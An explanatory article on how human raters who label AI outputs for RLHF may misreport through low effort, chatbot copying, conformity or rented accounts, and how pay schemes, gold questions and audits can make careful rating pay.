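# Strategic misreporting by human raters, and whether incentives and checks prevent it

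## Who rates AI outputs, and what counts as misreporting?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's comparisons of its outputs. A rater labels items or compares outputs for a requester, the company or researcher that pays for the labels and uses them. A rater misreports strategically when they give a label that differs from their considered judgement, or give one without forming a judgement, because they gain by it.

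The problem predates chatbots and arises wherever someone pays for opinions they cannot check. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 payment schemes for such cases. Its examples include drug trials, where only the patients know which side effects they felt, and policy advice, where nobody observes what the rejected policy would have done. Comparisons of two chatbot answers are often hard to check too, because there may be no answer key, and where one could exist, the requester would rather not pay for it on every item.

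### From a click to a trained model

An appendix to *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024) describes how Meta collected ratings for its Llama 2 chat models. The rater types a prompt and sees two responses, which Meta drew from different variants of the model so that they would vary. The rater picks one using written criteria, then grades how much better it is: significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure.

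*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) lists the steps that follow rating. If several raters judged the same outputs, the requester combines their judgements, for instance by majority. Engineers then use the comparisons to fit a reward model, which scores new outputs during training. Finally, they adjust the chat model by reinforcement learning until it tends to produce high-scoring outputs.

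The usual link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley–Terry model. In the version that Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, gives, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores $r$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If the scores are equal, the rater is equally likely to pick either answer, and if A scores 2.2 higher, A has about a 90% chance of being picked. Engineers set the reward model's parameters to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The reward model then scores answers that no rater saw, so a habit common among raters can affect scores well beyond the items they rated. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta gathered new comparisons before each new round of tuning, because a reward model quickly loses accuracy on outputs unlike those it was trained on. Some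 other methods, such as direct preference optimization, train the chat model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, so they depend just as much on raters' choices.

### Who does the rating, and for what pay

AI companies often find raters through an intermediary. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes partnerships with data work platforms whose workers do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Tech Policy Press reported in 2026 that SOMO, a Dutch research centre that studies multinational corporations, had counted almost 500 companies in AI data collection and labelling. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together used at least 30 intermediaries. Some intermediaries, such as Sama, are outsourcing firms with their own employees. Others, such as Scale AI's Outlier, pay independent contractors by the task. SOMO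 notes that workers on these contractor platforms get paid only if the client approves their work.

One Venezuelan worker in Medellín, whom AFP interviewed, earns between five and 25 US cents a task across five platforms. Mindrift, which the Pulitzer Center investigated in 2025, pays for each accurately completed task but not for the weeks that some workers spend waiting for tasks.

Specialists more often work by the hour. Mercor, a start-up that supplies experts to AI companies, hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* (2026), and a dermatologist there can make as much as $250 an hour. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* (2026) cites Mercor's own figures, which put its average at $111 an hour and the average for AI trainers generally at $31. A survey of US data workers by the Communications Workers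 of America union (CWA) found a median of $15. The figures differ partly because they cover different groups of people, and Mercor may also have an incentive to quote high pay because it is recruiting.

An hourly wage does not remove the pressure to hurry. In the CWA survey, more than half of the workers who get an estimated time per task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. A contractor in Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) saw her client cut the time for each task and withhold pay when she ran over. Mercor requires its contractors to install time-tracking software, and it told Mint that some of them had used AI to critique the AI. Such software is a fair check on hours but a much weaker check on whether contractors thought about the answers.

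Research papers describe bonuses for accuracy more often than these accounts of the trade do; the only bonus Mint mentions is $250 for recruiting someone else. The accounts more often describe removal from the platform. Bitter (2026) interviewed four workers at Uber's AI training arm for *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours, chaotic scheduling*; Uber had recently let two of them go. Dagens PS reports a worker's complaint that a platform closed their account over alleged cheating, which the worker denies, with $3,000 still unpaid. That is a heavy penalty compared with a few cents an item, but a penalty that workers cannot foresee gives them little guidance about which labels to submit.

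Some raters are unpaid users. ChatGPT, for example, sometimes shows a user two responses and asks them to choose one, and *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) assumes that these choices help train a later reward model. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes vetting such users by giving them answers from two models, one known to be stronger, and weighting their labels by how well they tell the two apart.

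### Four raters, one wrong-looking label

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how to get a landlord to repair a boiler. Answer A is short and correct. Answer B is long and friendly but gives a wrong legal deadline. Under the requester's guidelines, A is better, but four raters choose B.

Ruth read both answers but did not notice the wrong deadline, which is an honest error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists common forms of honest error: longer answers look more helpful to raters, raters choose fluent answers that are wrong, and a rater's labels drift over time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether labels also shift systematically with the rater's state during the work. If many raters tire in the same way, their errors will not cancel out.

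Omar noticed the deadline and still preferred B, because he thinks a worried tenant needs the fuller letter and will look up the date anyway. This is honest disagreement, and whether it counts as a mistake depends on what the requester wants raters for. Coyne separates three roles. Raters may extend the designers' own judgement to new cases, in which case the designers can overrule Omar whenever they disagree with him. They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may, as a representative sample of the public, have some authority over how the system behaves, in which case Omar's preference counts as a vote.

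Lena clicked the longer answer without reading either, which is low effort. Carl read both and judged A better, but chose B. He may expect the platform to compare his labels with those of colleagues who like long answers, or he may want chatbots to be warmer. Either way, he deliberately distorted his report. Strategic misreporting includes what Lena and Carl did, but not what Ruth and Omar did.

The requester gets the same record from all four, and agreement rates do not distinguish them. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites 76% agreement among the raters OpenAI screened for GPT-3 and 63% among Anthropic's, though both figures are now old. On a two-way choice, raters would agree about 63% of the time if each made independent honest errors on about a quarter of the pairs (0.75² + 0.25² ≈ 0.63). They would agree at roughly the same rate if they never erred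 but split three to one in taste on every pair, or if they agreed perfectly whenever they read the answers but each tossed a coin on a random half of the items.

Some raters try to answer but have no opinion to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, call this a "non-attitude", a term from survey research, where people asked the same question months apart gave nearly unrelated answers. In two datasets of human ratings, they removed the raters who contradicted themselves most. The majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Shifts this large are a good reason to care who is in the rater pool. They are weaker evidence that the removed raters had no preferences, because raters who have a view but don't bother to read will also contradict themselves.

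Low effort and deliberate misreporting distort ratings differently. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models a low-effort rater as one who labels with full commitment some of the time and at random otherwise. If committed raters would choose A nine times in ten, the score gap between A and B is 2.2. When 30% of labels are random, A's share falls to 78% and the fitted gap to about 1.3, but A stays ahead unless every label is random. If 30% of labels instead go to B on purpose, A's share falls to 63% and the gap to 0.5, and once half do, B overtakes A. Lazy raters are therefore dangerous mainly when they consistently favor one kind of answer, as Lena does when she clicks the longer one.

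Pay also affects the four causes differently. It affects low effort most directly, because Lena is weighing her time against her earnings. It affects deliberate distortion when pay caused the distortion. If Carl chose B to match his colleagues, he will stop once matching no longer pays. Pay reduces honest error only where more care would have caught the mistake. Other errors require clearer instructions, fact-checking and expert raters. Pay should not affect honest disagreement at all. If a requester docks Omar's pay for dissenting, Omar will probably choose A next time and become a strategic rater instead of an honest one. For this reason, Coyne holds that tests of agreement between raters are inappropriate when the raters represent a population or hold authority.

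### What the requester cannot see

Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which a principal pays an agent for work that the principal can only partly observe. In Liu and colleagues' version, the company announces how it will pay, and the rater then chooses a level of effort by weighing the value of the money against the trouble. The company sees the label but not the effort or the rater's signal, which is what the rater privately observed or thought about the item before reporting. The company also cannot judge the rater by the finished model, because post-training mixes data from many human and AI sources.

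Under flat pay, raters receive the same payment per item whatever label they give. Lehmann reasons that a self-interested agent will not form a view if doing so takes any effort, because nothing compensates for that effort. A rater who already has a view gains nothing by either reporting it or lying. Flat pay therefore gives raters no financial reason to take care, but plenty of people do careful work on flat pay out of conscience or habit, and the argument doesn't establish how many raters need a financial reason.

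Requesters can tie pay directly to label quality in two ways. A gold question is an item whose answer the requester already knows, mixed in with ordinary items to test the rater. A trusted check is a second rating of an ordinary item by someone the requester trusts, which the requester compares with the rater's label. Liu and colleagues study a contract that pays a base wage, plus a bonus if the rater does well enough on the gold questions. A requester with neither tool can still compare raters with one another, but then a rater's incentive to be honest depends on what the other raters report.

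For example, suppose Ruth and Omar compare two answers, one of which is better and equally likely to appear first or second. Each judges correctly four times in five, independently of the other, and the requester pays each of them a dollar if their labels match. If Omar reports honestly, Ruth matches him 68% of the time by also reporting honestly (0.8² + 0.2²), but only 50% of the time by always clicking the first answer. The same is true for Omar, so honesty on both sides is an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no one gains by departing alone. But if Omar always clicks the first answer, Ruth is certain to earn the dollar by doing the same. That is also an equilibrium, and it pays them both more than honesty does.

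If the requester instead pays a dollar for matching the known answer to a gold question, Ruth expects 80 cents from reporting honestly and 50 cents from clicking the first answer, regardless of what Omar does. Honesty is then a dominant strategy, meaning one that is at least as good as any other whatever other people do. Because honesty is more robust when it is a dominant strategy, Lehmann advises against paying raters by comparison with their peers wherever verification is possible.

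Both calculations assume Ruth has already read the pair. If the effort of reading it is as bad for her as losing 40 cents, she nets 40 cents by reading and 50 cents by clicking without reading, so even a gold question with a bonus can fail to motivate any effort.

### Raters who care what happens to the label

Everything so far assumes that raters want money for little effort. Lehmann states this assumption explicitly. His agent gains only from the principal's pay and does not care what the principal does with the information. A looser version lets the agent also care about reputation with the principal. Lehmann contrasts this agent with a policy adviser who has political beliefs and may slant the advice to get the decision they favour. Economists treat the adviser's case as a separate kind of game, called strategic information transmission, and Lehmann thinks it needs different mechanisms.

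The distinction also applies to AI raters, who Rawat warns may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated. Payment rules can steer a rater who cares only about pay, because the requester controls everything that rater wants. If a rater also cares about the trained model, the requester doesn't know how much pay it would take to outweigh that interest. In the gold-question example, honesty was worth 30 cents more to Ruth than clicking blindly, but she may accept that loss if influencing the model is worth more to her. She may not have to accept any loss, because the contested questions on which someone would most want to influence a model are the least likely to have a known answer.

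It is unclear how many raters have such a stake. One Mercor contractor told Mint that she jokes with friends about training AI to take her job someday. Nothing suggests that she distorts her ratings, though she has some stake in the result. Payment rules cannot influence ChatGPT users who rate outputs without pay.

In theory, raters have an opportunity to misreport strategically. A rule is strategyproof when honest reporting is a dominant strategy for everyone. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) recounts a proof by Kleine Buening and colleagues that RLHF is not strategyproof, because a rater can steer the trained model by changing how often they choose each answer. The 2026 paper adds that RLHF would converge to a strategyproof voting rule if raters could control only which answer they favour, and not how strongly. The two results differ in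 how much room a rater has to exaggerate, and neither involves the rater's pay.

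## What can a rater gain from a bad label?

Lena saves time by clicking the longer answer without reading either one. How much that time is worth to her depends on how the requester pays.

### More labels per hour

Suppose a platform pays 10 cents per comparison, whichever label a rater chooses. Lena, one of its raters, takes about a minute to read and judge both answers, so careful work earns her $6 an hour. Clicking the longer answer takes ten seconds and earns her $36 an hour. If the platform has only 60 comparisons for her that hour, she earns $6 either way, but clicking the longer answer lets her finish in ten minutes and spend the other fifty on something else.

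Lena would still gain by clicking without reading if the platform paid only for correct labels. If she is right four times in five when she reads and half the time when she doesn't, she would earn $4.80 an hour by reading and $18 by clicking. Careful work pays only if a wrong label costs her more than the ten cents she would have earned for it, for instance because the platform removes raters who make too many mistakes.

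It is harder to find out how many people act on this incentive. *The Experimenters' Dilemma* (Gupta, Rigotti and Wilson, 2021) compared students in a university laboratory, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (a marketplace for small online tasks) and participants on Prolific (a similar platform aimed at academic researchers). They did not label data but played four short games for money, two of which tested whether they were paying attention. In one, cooperating earned a player $17 instead of $16 if the other player cooperated, and $12 instead of $10 if the other player did not. Cooperating also raised the two players' combined earnings, so there was no good reason to refuse unless a player mainly wanted to beat the other one. The researchers also reversed the order of the options for some players, to catch people who click whatever comes first.

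They estimated that 60% of the 548 participants on Mechanical Turk chose without regard to the payoffs, compared with 19% of the 385 on Prolific and 14% of the 74 in the laboratory. All of these participants had passed a comprehension quiz. Some of the noise on Mechanical Turk came from people picking the first option, a pattern that did not show up in the other two groups.

Gupta and colleagues measured noise, which would look the same whether a participant misread the payoffs, had a child in the room or clicked through to save time. The online participants also had less at stake, since an observation cost the researchers about $3 on Mechanical Turk and $4.40 on Prolific, compared with $22 in the laboratory. The study is good evidence that inattention was common on Mechanical Turk before chatbots arrived, but it doesn't show how much of that inattention was a deliberate way to earn more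 per hour.

### A chatbot's answer

Raters can now also get a chatbot to do the work. This is easiest to detect when the task requires typing, because pasting leaves traces. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate by Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers used chatbots to summarise texts. Xu and Malkin's own figures, from July and August 2025, are much higher for Mechanical Turk and much lower for Prolific.

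Xu and Malkin gave 250 people in the United States a survey about drones and privacy that asked for typed and multiple-choice answers. The basic version paid $1.25 for five minutes, or $15 an hour. Their software recorded keystrokes, copying and pasting. They flagged anyone who copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, anyone who pasted at least once for every typed answer, and anyone who admitted to using AI. In the basic version, these criteria flagged 4 of 50 participants on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk (84%).

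All of these participants had approval rates above 98%, meaning earlier requesters had accepted nearly all their work. This should worry requesters who use approval rates to screen raters.

The 84% figure is uncertain. Xu and Malkin had no independent way to confirm who had used a chatbot. Their method would miss someone who photographs the questions and pastes only a few of the answers, and they suspect that some people on Mechanical Turk who admitted to using a chatbot were clicking at random. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so there may have been fewer than 49 people behind the 49 accounts. The participants were also taking a survey, not working as raters supplied to an AI company by an intermediary. And the survey was run before browser agents, which can fill in a whole form without any pasting, became generally available, so the current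 rate could be quite different. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a lower figure from another survey, in which 34% of Prolific participants said that they used chatbots for open-ended questions.

The suspected users may not have saved any time. Their median time on the survey was about ten minutes, against six for everyone else, though the difference was not statistically significant. Perhaps they wanted to save effort, or had several jobs open at once. If people paste mainly because they get tired or bored, more of them should do it in a longer survey, but Xu and Malkin flagged only 1 of 50 people in a ten-minute version on Prolific, which paid twice as much. This is weak evidence against the idea because the numbers are so small.

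The multiple-choice questions are more relevant to RLHF, because a preference label is a multiple-choice answer. Three current chatbots answered the survey's comprehension question correctly when the researchers tried them, yet only 67% of the suspected chatbot users got it right, compared with 91% of the others. Xu and Malkin guess that the suspected users pasted in their written answers and clicked through the rest without reading. If so, careless clicking may be a bigger problem for preference data than chatbot use. However, 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, while 145 of the 153 others came from Prolific, so the gap may reflect differences between the platforms as much as chatbot use.

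Raters who lose one shortcut may also take another. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for a second group of 51 Mechanical Turk workers, they estimated that at least 27% still used a chatbot, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation.

Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers who collect such data between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected typed answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen answers that they believed a chatbot had written. This is a share of researchers, so it doesn't measure what share of raters paste. Of those 44, 28 treated unusually fast completion as a warning sign, although Xu and Malkin found that suspected users were, if anything, slower. Seventeen researchers rejected submissions and 17 blocked workers, but most of the signs they relied on were matters of judgement, so some of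 those workers may have written their answers themselves.

Copying from a chatbot is even harder to detect when raters compare two answers. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* that detectors look for a writing style, which a click on answer A doesn't have. Two raters who take their labels from the same chatbot will often agree, sometimes more often than two who read carefully. If a requester rewards agreement, raters could therefore earn more by copying than by reading. Zhang and colleagues simulated the cheating raters in their tests, so they did not measure how often real raters copy.

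Requesters pay a person to learn what a person thinks, so it matters when a rater submits a chatbot's labels, even if those labels are better than the rater's own. Zhang and colleagues accept that they sometimes are, but a requester could get them directly from the chatbot far more cheaply.

Raters may lose some of that independence even when they mean to keep it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested how 410 raters respond when the requester openly shows them a chatbot's suggested labels for subjective tasks. The raters worked no faster but felt more confident, and their labels shifted strongly towards the suggestions. Although nobody cheated in this experiment, it suggests that raters who ask a chatbot for a second opinion, intending to decide for themselves, may often end up reporting the chatbot's opinion.

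### The label that other people expect

Carl, who judged the shorter answer better but chose the longer one, may gain by agreeing with whoever checks his work. Suppose 80% of his colleagues choose the longer answer regardless of content, and the platform pays a 10-cent bonus for matching a randomly chosen colleague. When Carl prefers the shorter answer, he earns an average of 2 cents by saying so and 8 cents by choosing the longer one. The bonus therefore gives him a reason to misreport only when he disagrees with the majority, and those are the items on which the requester would learn most from him.

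A platform can create similar pressure without a bonus. Xu and Malkin required an approval rate above 98%, so a rater with 100 completed tasks would lose access to studies like theirs after a second rejection. If Carl thinks a reviewer likes long answers, he could lose future work as well as a few cents by disagreeing.

The best account of this in AI rating is Varsha Bansal's Guardian report on raters who assess Google's AI products for a contractor, GlobalLogic. Casilli (2025) reprints it in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. Bansal spoke to ten current and former employees. One said that several raters assess the same case, and that those who disagree hold "consensus meetings", in which the more domineering rater bullies the other into changing their answer. The rater who gives in gets to end the argument. Bansal does not mention a bonus for agreement.

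This is one worker's description, and a changed label is a misreport only if the rater still thinks the original label was right. If Carl's colleague shows him that an answer contains a false legal deadline, Carl should change his mind, and his new label would be honest. Antonio Casilli, a sociologist whom Bansal interviewed, expects the outcome to depend partly on the raters' motivation and cultural capital, which would make the final label a poor record of what each rater thought. Google told the Guardian that ratings are one of many data points it uses to measure its systems and do not directly affect its models.

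### Extra accounts and invented qualifications

A rater with several accounts can take on more work than a platform would give one person, and can keep working after a ban. Falsely claiming a degree or an address in a richer country can give a rater access to better-paid tasks. Journalists have documented these practices in some detail, but they haven't documented how common they are.

Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarises an investigation by the magazine Inc. into Scale AI's work for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. Internal documents described contributors who submitted gibberish, false information and chatbot-written reasoning to a programme that was supposed to use experts. Former contractors said many of these people still got paid. One former manager said clients asked for particular degrees, but nobody checked whether contributors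 had them. Some contributors returned after the company caught them, using a VPN, which hides a user's location.

Scale AI replied that the story was full of inaccuracies and that its safeguards removed spam before anything reached a customer. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because spam could have been very common among the submissions and much rarer in the data that Google received. The reporting gives no rate for either.

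AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a market in rater accounts on Facebook and WhatsApp. When its reporters posed as a buyer, a seller asked for $70 for an account on Scale AI's Outlier and said it paid $35 an hour. At that wage, a buyer would recover the price in two hours. After the reporters paid, the seller demanded more money twice and never handed over the account, so some of this market is fraud against other workers.

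The reporters then posed as an account owner offering 40% of the earnings to anyone who would do the work. One man who replied said the Canadian owner of another account already gave him 50%. On an account that pays $35 an hour, a 40% share would give the person doing the rating $14 an hour and the owner $21. Another man said Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. All these people were advertising their services, so they had reason to exaggerate. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass an identity check, and that it investigates suspicious accounts and deactivates them where necessary.

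A borrowed account does not necessarily produce bad labels. The man with the Canadian account told the reporters that poor work leads to suspensions, so he had a reason to be careful. But if the requester wanted to know what Canadians prefer, even his most careful label is misleading. If one person controls several accounts, a requester who compares them may also mistake that person's repeated answers for agreement between independent raters.

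### More hours on the clock

Outlier pays by the hour, according to Nieman Lab, which has reported on journalists who take this work. Hourly pay removes Lena's reason to rush, but it may encourage her to work more slowly than she needs to. At $35 an hour, she earns $11.67 for a 20-minute task and $17.50 if she stretches it to 30 minutes.

She gains this extra money only when work is scarce. If another task is always waiting, she will earn $35 for the hour either way, and stretching the first task only lets her work less hard. But tasks do run out. One of the men who answered AlgorithmWatch's advertisement said no new tasks had appeared on his account that week.

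Raters paid by the hour could gain by prolonging their work, but there is little evidence that they do. The raters in Bansal's report describe the opposite pressure, from managers who wanted tasks done faster, and some companies use time-tracking software. Prolonging work might harm the labels less than rushing, because a rater who spends ten extra minutes on a task may spend some of them reading.

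### A stake in the winner

All these gains depend on how the requester or platform treats the rater. A rater may also favour an answer because they have an interest in the model that wrote it. The clearest opportunities are on public rankings such as Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and the site turns their votes into scores. A company can use a high rank in its marketing, and other people bet on the rankings. Struct, a site that lists prediction markets, shows one on whether Meta will have the top model this year, which pays out according to the Arena leaderboard. Another, on whether a new Claude Mythos model would enter the leaderboard with a score of at least 1530, had $77,500 in trades.

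*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) and *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) both find that voters with a stake in the result can shift vote-based rankings, at least where the site lacks adequate defences.

Close rankings can be fragile even without manipulation. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing the most influential 0.003% of votes can change which models rank highest. That is a worst case, and removing a random 0.003% would usually matter far less. The three studies show that voters have an opportunity to manipulate rankings, but not that anyone has done so.

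Leaderboard voters are also unpaid volunteers, whereas a paid rater usually gets whatever tasks the platform assigns. A paid rater could still own shares in an AI company or care how the trained model will behave, but we can infer little from leaderboard evidence about how often such interests affect paid labels.

### When the job leaves no time for care

Some labels that look like cheating are responses to working conditions. A Google rater in the report that Casilli reprinted had 30 minutes for each task when she started, but only 15 six months later. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each. Reading two such responses at an ordinary pace takes around four minutes, which leaves about eleven to check every claim in them. Managers first told another rater, Rebecca Jackson-Artis, that quality mattered more than quantity. Two months later, a supervisor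 asked her to "just get the numbers done". Wages started at $16 an hour for general raters and $21 for more specialised ones.

A rater in this position may skip the fact-checking and pick the answer that sounds better. This looks the same as what Lena did, but Lena was free to take longer and chose not to, while this rater risks a reprimand for every task that runs over. If the requester adds stricter accuracy checks and keeps the timer as it is, the rater has to choose between failing a check and running over time. A longer timer would improve the labels more than stricter checks would.

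Unclear or unsuitable tasks have a similar effect. One rater told the Guardian that the guidelines changed too quickly for anyone to apply them consistently. In December 2024, Google told its contractors that raters could no longer skip prompts for lack of expertise. They had to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. One rater had to check the accuracy of an answer on astrophysics, a subject he said he had "no knowledge" of. He can only guess, whatever the bonus or penalty, so the simplest remedy is to let him skip the question.

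Removing raters for reasons unrelated to their labels also weakens the incentive to be careful. According to Landymore, memos and guidelines at Scale AI called for excluding or removing contributors from particular countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. A careful rater in Nairobi would lose the work along with the spammers and have a new reason to rent a Canadian account. All six people who offered to work on the account AlgorithmWatch advertised were Kenyan. AlgorithmWatch suggests this may be because Remotasks, another Scale AI platform, employed many people in Kenya until it closed its business there in March 2024. If so, the closure left trained raters whose easiest way back to the work was to use someone else's identity.

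Job insecurity has a similar effect. Tom's Hardware reports that Google laid off more than 200 contractors who worked on its AI products. Some heard that their project was winding down, while others suspected that complaints about pay and conditions were the real reason. A rater who expects to be laid off risks less by doing the job badly.

Liu and colleagues quote a Reddit user, who claimed to have earned almost $2,000 on Outlier, complaining that people try to cheat the system and then protest when the platform removes them without pay. An anonymous post is weak evidence, but the accounts of bad conditions also come mostly from a few workers who chose to speak to journalists. None of these reports compares the labels of well-treated and badly treated raters doing the same task, so it is hard to say how much of the problem better conditions would solve.

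Xu and Malkin's results suggest that higher pay for a single task would not be enough. They offered $15 an hour on both Prolific and Mechanical Turk, but flagged ten times as large a share of participants on Mechanical Turk. The difference could come from how people on each platform expect requesters to treat them, or from who still works there after years of complaints about data quality, and a single requester cannot change either much by paying more.

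## How much checking makes careful work pay?

Lena has a reason to read the answers once enough of her pay depends on whether her labels are right, and five numbers determine how much is enough.

Careful work on an item takes time and trouble worth *c* to the rater. The requester checks a fraction *p* of the items, using gold questions or trusted checks, and pays a bonus *B* for each check the rater passes. A careful rater passes with probability *h*, and a careless one with probability *l*. The rater doesn't know in advance which items the requester will check.

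Careful work then earns *pBh* per item on average, minus the effort *c*, and careless work earns *pBl*. Flat pay on top makes no difference, because both kinds of rater get it. So careful work pays when

$$pB(h-l) \ge c$$

Suppose reading and judging a pair of answers takes Lena effort she values at 20 cents. Careful raters pass 95% of checks, and someone who tosses a coin passes 50%. If the requester checks 5% of items, the bonus for each passed check has to be at least 0.20 / (0.05 × 0.45), or about $8.89. If it checks 20% of items, about $2.22 is enough.

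A careful rater earns the same on average in both cases, about 42 cents per item. Since checks also cost money, the requester seems to do better with fewer checks and a larger bonus. If an expert charges $5 per check, checking costs 25 cents per item at the 5% rate and $1 at the 20% rate. By the same logic, the requester could check one item in a thousand and offer a $444 bonus, but few raters would trust that offer, and a careful rater could work for days without receiving any bonus.

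Raters can also be careful to different degrees. De Alfaro, Faella and colleagues (2016), in *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations*, let each rater choose an error rate *e*, at an effort *f*(*e*) per item that rises as the error rate falls. Each rater labels *k* items, the supervisor checks one of them with probability *p*, and a wrong answer on the checked item costs the rater a penalty *C*. Raters then keep their error rate below a target ε if

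$$p > \frac{-f'(\varepsilon)\,k}{C}$$

The numerator is the extra effort, over all *k* items, needed to lower the error rate slightly further once it has reached the target. As before, a larger penalty allows fewer checks.

De Alfaro and colleagues object that the number of checks grows in proportion to the number of raters. That is a serious problem for a teacher whose students grade each other's homework, because the teacher's time is fixed. It is less serious for an AI company, whose checking costs per label stay the same as it buys more labels.

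Their solution is to arrange the raters in layers. The supervisor checks a few raters at the top, each of whom shares an item with several raters in the layer below, and so on down. The supervisor's workload then stays fixed however many raters there are. If the target error rate is 10%, the penalty has to be only 25% larger than if the supervisor checked every rater directly. However, raters need to know which layer they are in. Otherwise, a large enough group has another equilibrium in which everyone gives the same answer to every question and is better off than if they all worked honestly. The scheme also requires items with objectively right answers, which many comparisons of chatbot answers lack.

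### Why not fine careless raters?

In theory, a fine would be cheaper than a bonus. Suppose the requester pays 22 cents per item, checks 5% of items and fines the rater $8.89 for each failed check. A careful rater loses about 2 cents per item to fines, leaving 20 cents, which just covers the effort. A careless rater loses the whole 22 cents on average. The requester gets the same work for 20 cents per item instead of 42 cents with a bonus.

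A requester cannot collect an $8.89 fine from someone who has earned 22 cents, because that person can close the account. Economists call this limited liability, meaning that a rater can lose no more than the pay at stake. The incentive therefore has to be a bonus. A guesser also wins the bonus half the time, so the requester ends up paying careful raters more than their effort costs them, by about 22 cents per item in the example.

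*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that without this limit, the requester gets the ideal amount of effort at no extra cost, however few items it checks, if the rater doesn't mind risk and money can flow in either direction. In Lena's case, the requester could charge her 22 cents per item to compete for the $8.89 bonuses, but few raters would probably pay to work.

A platform can put more pay at stake by holding it back. At 22 cents an item, it would have to hold the pay for about 40 items before it could take $8.89 for a failed check. Platforms that pay only after the client approves the work can do this. But withheld pay motivates careful work only if careful raters expect to receive it. If a platform refused three payments in ten for reasons unrelated to quality, the gap in expected pay between careful and careless work would shrink by 30%, and the necessary bonus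 would rise from $8.89 to $12.70.

### When careless labels usually pass

The bonus depends heavily on how often a careless rater passes. The 50% figure is right for a rater who tosses a coin, but Lena clicks the longer answer, so she will pass more often if the longer answer is right in most of the gold questions. The requester can prevent this by choosing gold questions so that the longer answer is right in only half of them.

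The problem is worse when an AI model suggests a label and the rater only has to confirm or correct it. A careless rater who accepts every suggestion is then as accurate as the model. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) shows that pay based on accuracy can stop motivating careful work when the AI is most reliable. It proposes adding "sentinel tasks", on which the reward for effort does not depend on how often the AI naturally makes mistakes. For example, a requester could plant wrong suggestions in some items, so that anyone who accepts every suggestion gets all of those items wrong.

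The table shows how much this matters if the requester checks 5% of items and careful raters still pass 95% of checks at a cost of 20 cents per item.

| What the careless rater does | Checks passed | Smallest bonus | Careful rater's average pay per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 50% | $8.89 | $0.42 |
| Clicks the longer answer, which is right 70% of the time | 70% | $16.00 | $0.76 |
| Accepts AI suggestions that are right 90% of the time | 90% | $80.00 | $3.80 |
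| Accepts AI suggestions, but every checked item has a planted error | 0% | $4.21 | $0.20 |

Planted errors don't help against a rater who privately asks a chatbot, because the requester doesn't control what the chatbot suggests. Liu and colleagues argue that gold questions should have clear answers, so that the checks don't penalise raters for differences of opinion. But chatbots can probably answer those questions correctly too, so a rater who copies from one may pass nearly every check.

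Raters can also learn to spot the gold questions. According to *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021), gold questions drawn from a small pool come up repeatedly, and workers flag them. De Alfaro and colleagues add that raters can find gold questions by comparing their items to see which ones they share. If Lena recognises half of the gold questions and reads only those, the bonus has to be roughly twice as large. A larger pool would help, but requesters often turn to crowds of raters because right answers are hard to get.

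In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues propose a check that needs no answer key. The requester shows a rater some of the same items twice and counts how often the two labels agree. This suits questions of taste, because Omar can disagree with everyone else and still be consistent. But their model assumes that careless raters label at random, which this check would catch. Someone who always clicks the longer answer without reading will be perfectly consistent, so the check would miss Lena.

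### One test with a pass mark

Requesters can also combine several checks into one test and pay one bonus to each rater who passes. Suppose a batch of 200 items contains ten gold questions, and the pass mark is eight. A careful rater who has a 95% chance of getting each question right has about a 98.8% chance of passing, compared with about 5.5% for a guesser.

Assume for now that Lena either reads every item or guesses on every item. Reading all 200 takes effort she values at $40, and a bonus of about $43 for passing the test makes it worthwhile. This leaves her a little over $2 beyond the value of her effort, compared with about $44 if the requester pays a separate bonus for each passed check. The test is cheaper because guessers rarely pass it, whereas they pass half of the individual checks.

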